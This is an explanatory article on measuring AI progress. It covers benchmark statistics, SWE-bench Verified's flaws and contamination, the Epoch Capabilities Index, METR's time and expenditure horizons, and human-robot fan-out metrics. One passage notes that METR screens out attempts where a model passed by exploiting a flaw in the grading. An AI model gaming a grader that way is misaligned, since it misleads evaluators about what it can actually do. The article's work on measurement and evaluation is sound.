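Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so benchmark builders have to decide how many times to run each task and how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on every task and gets five attempts at each. Its average score is 50%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the expected score is 97%, and if all five must succeed, it is 3%. Counting any success might be better for measuring a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying, while requiring every attempt to succeed is better for work such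 as accounting, where the books need to be right every month.

Counting a single success also rewards luck. A model with a 10% chance of passing a task has a 41% chance of passing it at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of passing it at least twice. McFadyen and colleagues therefore counted a task as within a model's reach only after two successful attempts.

More repeats cannot make up for having too few tasks. The FrontierMath results above come from 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 problems. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

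Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, publishes margins of error with its scores. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports its rankings for the last week of November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall with 1527 ± 10 points, and another Gemini model was second with 1520 ± 5. Under the article's rule, these two count as tied because the gap is within the margin of error. Even the 15-point gap between first and third would mean winning only about 52% of votes under the usual formula for such ratings. Rankings also differ by task. Claude Fable 5.2 was first for building web pages but eighth overall, a point behind the much older Claude Opus 4.6. Because the scores measure preference, a wrong answer can win if it is more persuasive than a correct one.

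### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also become less valid after its release, because models learn from the published material and developers adjust their methods to it. SWE-bench Verified was once the standard test of AI coding. Each task gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the resulting code. Passing these tests does not guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the change. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older one and keeping 500. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

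The best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in unimportant details. One task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
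- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure applies to the audited tasks, not the whole benchmark, and the audit concentrated on tasks that a model had failed, where faults were most likely. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, its highest possible score would be around 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

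Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. SWE-bench is exposed to this because its tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the official solutions and might have revealed parts of them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The results are good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised their scores.

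Contamination raises scores more when tests are faulty. A model that works only from the description will probably not choose the name `get_annotation`, so its correct code fails, while a model that remembers the original fix will use that name and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the project had added in a later release. As scores approach the maximum, the tasks that still separate models are increasingly ones where remembering the fix helps more than coding skill.

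OpenAI switched to the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and said it would invest in privately written tests. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also notes there that it significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026, so a jump in its scores around then might not reflect better models.

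Private tasks reduce contamination, but developers can still tune their systems to a test without having seen the answers. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen in good faith, because researchers keep whichever methods raise the score. When there are many attempts, luck raises the top score further. The competition described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which used an earlier set of ARC puzzles, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. If 1,000 equally good entries each had an independent 20% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles, the best would score about 32% by luck alone. On new puzzles, the same entry would score around 20%.

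The same competition had a good defence against faulty tasks. The organisers asked two to ten members of the public to try each puzzle, and kept it only if at least two solved it. This is harder to do for a coding benchmark, where one attempt might take a skilled person hours.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Even well-made benchmarks saturate, often quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the hardest tests of late 2025, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 the following September. The paper also describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links old tests to new ones so that a trend can continue after each test saturates.

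The index's S-shaped curve has this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the ability needed to score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, they estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The equation then predicts WinoGrande scores of σ(1.60), or 83%, for GPT-4 and σ(2.65), or 93%, for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, it predicts σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−2.7), or 6%, for GPT-4 and σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.45), or 61%, for GPT-5. The same 1.05 difference in ability produces a gap of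 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 55 on the harder benchmark.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a newer model has taken only the harder test and scored 80%. Since σ(1.39) is 80%, its ability is 2.5 + 1.39/3, or about 2.96. We can now compare it with a model that has taken only WinoGrande, even though the two have no test in common.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' abilities. They found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The method depends on overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models, so they excluded any model with scores on fewer than four. They also fixed WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, because otherwise many sets of numbers would fit equally well. For example, doubling every slope while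 halving every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The published index uses the same approach but rescales the results.

The resulting abilities predict other measurements fairly well. They account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests the index measures a real and fairly general capability, at least for tasks with clear right answers.

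A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted there. A second analysis of almost the same data found one main factor resembling general ability and another that its author called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A buyer who needs a model to read scanned receipts would be better off using a relevant benchmark than the index.

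Faults in the underlying benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, also affect the index. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are unreliable because few models have scored well on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too high. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information, so if the field produces many mathematics tests, the index will tend to lean towards mathematics.

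### Weighting tasks by what people ask

GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but Mowshowitz reports mostly negative reactions to Astra from users, except for some working on very hard problems. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. Staff complained about its writing and said it stopped too early on large coding jobs. Reactions collected for a newsletter are weak evidence about users in general, but they suggest that the index's implicit weights differ from those some customers would choose.

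*A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, a July 2025 Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, proposes weighting tasks by how people use AI. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the prices of what households buy. The simplest weight would be the time people spend on each use, but Cowen thinks willingness to pay would probably be better. Many benchmarks consist of olympiad mathematics and other hard problems, whereas most people in 2025 wanted help with homework, travel plans, recipes or standard legal questions.

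Cowen expected such a measure to show much faster progress since 2022 than the hard tests did, followed by much slower progress in future, because many everyday answers were already too good to improve much. An invented example shows how this could happen:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| Hard problems | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Equal weights | 27.5% | 57.5% | 88% |
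| Basket: 90% everyday, 10% hard | 45.5% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

The first and second upgrades are worth 30 and 30.5 points with equal weights, but 42 and 7 points with the basket.

The basket is the better guide for someone whose questions resemble it. But what people ask depends on what they think the model can do. Few people in 2023 would have given a chatbot a day's programming work, so a basket from that year would give such work almost no weight, and a model that learned to do it would barely improve its score. Cowen acknowledges that baskets change and suggests estimating how people will use AI five years from now, though he calls this more speculative. If hard problems grew to half of all use in the example above, the second upgrade would add 30.5 points instead of 7.

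Cowen wants to keep the hard tests. They can still measure improvement after everyday answers stop getting noticeably better, and many of the most important problems, such as those in the biosciences, are hard. Time spent is a particularly poor guide to the value of solving them, since a single new drug could be worth more than a great many recipes. Willingness to pay would capture some of that value, but most of the people who would benefit from a discovery don't pay for the model that helped to make it.

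## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work instead of points on a test. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on which tasks METR includes and on how long people took to do them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which is based on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the person has a program that tests trading strategies and has to make it run 30 times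 faster.

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an estimate.

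Each model then attempts every task several times in a harness. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now runs each one six times. Each attempt is recorded as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a score, METR converts it to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. For the eight-hour machine learning tasks, the threshold is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. Before calculating anything, METR's reviewers look for attempts in which the model succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and check whether the model had enough tokens.

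The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the same S-shaped function σ that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β describe the model. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A task's difficulty here comes entirely from how long people needed, whereas a benchmark's difficulty in the Epoch index comes from the models' own scores.

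Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Task length in human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
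| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, we run the calculation backwards. Since σ(1.386) is 80%, the task must be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, which makes it about 48 minutes long. The 95% horizon is about eight minutes, and the 99% horizon is just over one minute.

Two models with the same 50% horizon can have quite different slopes. If the slope in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 22 minutes instead of 48. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but some models have a wider gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who needed work to succeed four times out of five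 would have gained very little from the upgrade, even though the 50% horizon was a record.

### What the hours mean

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model runs. When a model succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a human would. METR lists this point first in its FAQ, presumably because many people read the chart as showing how long an agent can work alone.

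A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. In METR's data, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures would therefore be on tasks it never gets right, which limits the value of retrying a failed job. Assuming even odds on the mixed tasks,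 a second attempt would succeed after only about a sixth of failures, compared with half if the model had even odds on every task.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

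In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Most of this change came from the change in tasks, so an estimated growth rate can shift even when the models stay the same. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and regards the new set as better overall.

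The latest estimate shows much faster growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. A 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in under ten months, around September 2027, which is earlier than the earliest date in the 2025 extrapolation.

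However, combining estimates from different task sets can give a different doubling time. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 27 hours takes 3.9 doublings, and about 19 months separate the two estimates, so each doubling would have taken nearly five months, not 3.6. The new tasks may be harder or easier for models than old tasks of the same length, so this mismatch is weak evidence against the 3.6-month figure, but it is a reason not to add the 27-hour estimate to an old chart and fit a trend line.

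The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning more easily where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. The horizon on checkable tasks could therefore grow rapidly while models improve much more slowly at, for example, choosing which research question to work on.

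### Why precision collapses near the top

METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The top of this range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the latest growth rate.

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, an evaluator needs tasks on both sides of that point. For a model with a two-hour horizon, METR has many shorter tasks the model mostly passes and a reasonable number of longer ones it mostly fails. METR had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6. The model's results on short tasks showed its horizon was at least several hours, which is why the lower limit is fairly close to the estimate. The upper limit depended on a handful of long tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond them.

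According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five were the only evidence, each would change the measured success rate by 20 percentage points. A success rate of 50% would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 22 points, treating repeated attempts at a task as a single observation. On the curve in the worked example, an error of 22 points near the middle corresponds to about 1.6 doublings, so the horizon could easily be three times too long or too short. The actual calculation reduces the error by using all the tasks, but the shorter ones add little information about a model that nearly always passes them.

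METR acknowledges the problem. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein describing the Opus 4.6 figure as extremely noisy. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the enlarged task set, released only a month earlier, as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the warning, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval overlaps so much with that of Opus 4.6 that the two can't establish which model had the longer horizon. The new tasks in the November report, which take people much longer than most of the old ones, were partly a response to this problem.

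The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this uncertainty, which METR leaves out of its own analysis, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Including people's failed attempts had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks of a minute or more, and METR leaves the failures out of its calculation. If half the people who try a task fail, it is probably harder than the successful times suggest.

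The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors in the horizons tend to affect all the models together. If METR chose long tasks that were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar proportion, and the slope of the trend would stay about the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows.

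*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming its shape, and found that difficulty hardly changes between two minutes and 30 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Some of the rapid growth in that period could come from the range where difficulty hardly changes, but all growth since then has been above it.

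A small number of tasks also makes the measure easier to game. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. The task topics are public, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. Goel also suspects that the horizon adds little information beyond a model's accuracy. Time horizons closely track the Epoch index, which combines ordinary benchmarks, and this gives the idea some support. On this view, the main advantage of the time horizon is its unit, which more people can understand.

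### The critics and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are contrived. A computer scores all of them, which favours tasks with a definite answer over ones that need judgement. None requires a model to cooperate or compete with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes. Witkin took these points from METR's own paper, which he credits for listing them.

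METR replies that unrealistic tasks affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. This comparison is limited by SWE-bench Verified's task times, which are guesses about how long each project's maintainers would need. Kwa and colleagues think these guesses may be especially low for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate growth.

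The messiness result is better evidence, but it covers only the range of messiness within METR's task set, where even the messiest task has automatic scoring. METR has since found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Results from inside companies are also lower. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, and Naam considers this gap a reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's chart. Witkin therefore seems right that the hours on the chart don't carry over to ordinary work. His stronger claim, that we can learn almost nothing from the chart, is harder to accept because the same upward trend appears on every set of tasks METR has tried.

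Witkin also objects that the people who set the times were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR says they are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that they were unfamiliar with the projects, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

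METR gave some real problems from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. By that measure, a four-hour horizon corresponds to between 13 and 48 minutes of work for someone who knows the project well. The experiment was small, but the gap is much larger than most of the statistical errors in the horizon. A company that wants to know how much of its experienced staff's work an agent could take over should probably start from these shorter times.

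The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have criticised the 50% bar. It seems odd to credit a model with four-hour tasks when it fails half of them, since an employee with that failure rate would soon lose their job. METR says a 99% bar would be impractical because it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If grading errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. METR adds that the choice of bar makes little difference to the trend. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

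That is a good defence of the growth rate, but a buyer who needs reliable work now would do better to look at the 80% horizon, which METR publishes next to the 50% one. METR expects horizons at still higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not been able to measure them. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon with no increase in the 80% horizon, which suggests that the two can diverge for a while even if they grow at the same rate over several years.

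Marcus and Davis also object that the chart covers only software, and METR largely agrees. In follow-up work on other kinds of task, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a four-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in one occupation and several days in another. The accountant from the earlier examples could not tell from METR's chart what the horizon for bookkeeping is, and would have to time some bookkeeping tasks to find out.

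### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out what the model costs to run. The philosopher Toby Ord imagines agents completing tasks three times as long each year. If the cost of running them also tripled, they would stay equally expensive relative to people. But if it rose faster, agents would become less competitive even as their horizons grew, and some of the apparent progress would come from spending more on computing. Both cases would look the same in METR's time horizons, because a pass counts the same whether it cost $5 or $5,000.

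The expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026, accounts for such costs. It is the budget at which humans start to score higher than the agent. It suits open-ended work, where a result can always be slightly improved and any pass mark would be arbitrary.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. The contest suits this purpose because every record is a measured speedup and the history shows what people achieved.

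METR first had to estimate what that human work cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 for each 1%. METR calls the figure very rough and says it applies to further improvements, so the early ones may well have cost less.

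Six AI models then worked on the problem separately. They started from a highly optimised record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

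The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Spending $3,300 on human labour would produce a speedup of about 1.3%, so an agent with that horizon matched people up to that point and then fell behind. The best agents were therefore already a reasonable purchase for small budgets, but they were much worse at turning a larger budget into further progress.

These results depend heavily on METR's estimate that each 1% cost people $2,500. If the true figure were more than about $6,700, Opus 4.8's 1.5% would have been good value even at the full $10,000, and the curves would not have crossed within the test. For that to be true, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.7, which is possible for a figure based on two interviews and a model's guesses. The estimate also covers only labour, so adding the contributors' computing costs would make the agents look better.

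The speedup doesn't reflect the quality of the ideas either. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. One low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 impressed him.

Newer models have done considerably better on a related contest, which concerns the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts a model's weights. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models and gives each model's best result as a share of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The 24-hour shares below follow from its raw results:

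| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's final result is ten times GPT-5.5's, but it ran for eight times as long. After one day each, Fable 5's result was about five times GPT-5.5's. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, which is a good sign for larger budgets, where METR's agents had struggled. We can't convert these shares into expenditure horizons without knowing what the runs cost and what people would have charged for the same improvement.

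## Measuring the effort a person spends directing an AI system

When METR measures a time horizon, the model works alone. In an office, two agents with the same horizon can take very different amounts of a person's time. Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language agents, because they wanted one operator to control several robots at once.

### Attention demand and fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described the cost of directing a robot with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot keeps working acceptably without human attention. A robot usually becomes less effective after its operator looks away, for instance because it reaches a rock it cannot get round. Neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below a minimum that the evaluator has chosen. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time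 the operator needs to get the robot going again. Three other measures follow from these:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

free time = 1 − attention demand

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Attention demand is the share of the operator's time one robot takes up, and fan-out is the number of robots one operator can keep busy. A car has almost no neglect time, which is the time it can run without the operator's attention, so its attention demand is close to 1 and a person can drive only one car at a time.

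Suppose a developer spends three minutes instructing a coding agent, which then works acceptably for 12 minutes before it needs more help. Its attention demand is 3/15, or 0.2, so the developer could in principle run five such agents, which is a fan-out of 5. If a newer agent works for 27 minutes after the same three minutes of instruction, its attention demand is 0.1 and its fan-out is 10. The other rows of this table show what happens to the formulas in three situations that Olsen and Goodrich warn about.

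| | Instruction (minutes) | Unattended work (minutes) | Attention demand | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Newer agent | 3 | 27 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Original agent at half speed | 3 | 24 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Newer agent that needs a detailed specification | 10 | 27 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Original agent with a distrustful user | 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 3 |

Running the original agent at half speed almost doubles its fan-out but doesn't increase the developer's hourly output. A fully occupied developer can start a new stretch of work every three minutes, or 20 an hour, whether they are running five normal agents or nine slow ones, and the agent does the same amount of work in each stretch. The newer agent is an improvement because it does more work for each instruction.

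A long neglect time also helps little if the instructions take too long to write. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works independently for long periods but accepts orders only in formal logic. The coding agent that needs a ten-minute specification has the same problem, and its attention demand is higher than the original agent's. Olsen and Goodrich also count the programming that makes a robot autonomous. If the developer spends five hours writing standing instructions for the newer agent and uses them for 100 stretches of work, that adds three minutes to each one. The interaction effort doubles to six minutes and the attention demand rises to 0.18, barely below the original agent's.

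A distrustful user steps in early, so the same agent can have a neglect time of 12 minutes with one developer and 6 with another. Some early interventions are justified. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed a robot heading into a dead end while it still appeared to be making good progress. A coding agent can likewise keep passing tests while building on a requirement it has misread, and an evaluator who relied on the tests alone would overestimate its neglect time.

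The table leaves out review time. If every three minutes of agent work takes one minute to review, interaction effort is seven minutes for the original agent (three to instruct and four to review) and 12 for the newer one. Fan-out then rises only from 2.7 to 3.25, instead of doubling from 5 to 10.

### Testing the fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. At first they measured neglect time in advance, by giving a robot a random starting point and goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. This method consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone, because users redirected them before they reached dead ends and gave them shorter, safer goals. It also did not account for a robot's ability to keep moving while its user is attending to it.

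They therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. To measure fan-out, they gave each user far more robots than anyone could manage and counted how many were active on average. Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out.

The main test had eight participants and three types of robot with identical controls. The simplest type stopped at every obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a route around those it could detect. Average fan-out rose from 1.46 with the simplest type to 5.11 with the most capable, while interaction effort stayed at around 3 for all three, as the formula predicts when the controls are the same. When Olsen and Wood gave participants a lower-resolution display that forced them to scroll, interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%. The measure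 can therefore help show whether an improvement comes from a more capable robot or from better controls.

Activity time divided by fan-out is the average time between commands, because the average number of active robots equals the rate at which the user gives commands multiplied by the average activity time. A developer who has more coding agents than they can supervise and sends 20 instructions in an hour spends an average of three minutes on each, including the reading and thinking in between. This works only if the developer is busy for the whole hour, because a coffee break would count as interaction effort. Olsen and Wood had a similar problem with early participants who took their payment without trying very hard, so they turned the later tests into races with cash prizes.

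Interaction effort rises with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. Choosing and remembering both take longer with more robots. If running many of the newer coding agents added one minute to each interaction, fan-out would fall from 10 to 31/4, or about 7.8. When a person controls several robots, entering the command is a minor part of the total effort, but it is the only part that an ordinary log records directly.

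### What people can record for language agents

Software keeps a detailed record of what a person types to a language agent, but usually not of what they read or think about. Each of the common indicators misses part of the effort:

| Indicator | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to acceptance | Number of exchanges before the person accepts the result | How long each exchange took, and whether the person settled for poor work |
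| Interventions | Inputs that correct, redirect or stop the agent | Watching without stepping in, and mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Active minutes | Time the person appears to spend on the job | Reading and thinking, if the software treats them as absence |
| Words typed | Length of the person's instructions | The thought behind a short message |
| Edits to the output | How much the person changed | Time spent checking parts that were already right |
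| Perceived workload | The person's own rating of how demanding the job was | The time it took, and differences in what people expect |

Suppose a developer reads an agent's code for 25 minutes, finds nothing wrong and types "looks good". The log records one turn, two words, no interventions and no edits. A count of active minutes would also miss the effort if the software treated 25 minutes without typing as a break.

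Several of these indicators can also improve for bad reasons. Interventions are easy to count in the usage logs of deployed products, but the count falls both when an agent gets better and when people stop watching it. Active minutes, which researchers can estimate from transcripts, fall when a reviewer starts to skim.

The number of turns a person takes to accept an answer depends on how strict their standard is. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to do four tasks, and evaluators scored the answers out of 8. Answers to bare requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" scored 5.67 on average and took one turn. Answers to requests that followed a short checklist (the model's role, the context and the answer format) also took one turn and scored 7.50. When the model asked clarifying questions first, answers scored 6.67 and took 1.96 turns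 on average.

Measured only by turns, the bare request was as efficient as the checklist. But as Ghosh points out, the evaluators never followed up on weak answers to the bare requests, as a real user often would. The number of turns also leaves out the time it takes to fill in the checklist. For a fair comparison, the evaluators would need to set a standard in advance and continue each conversation until the answer met it.

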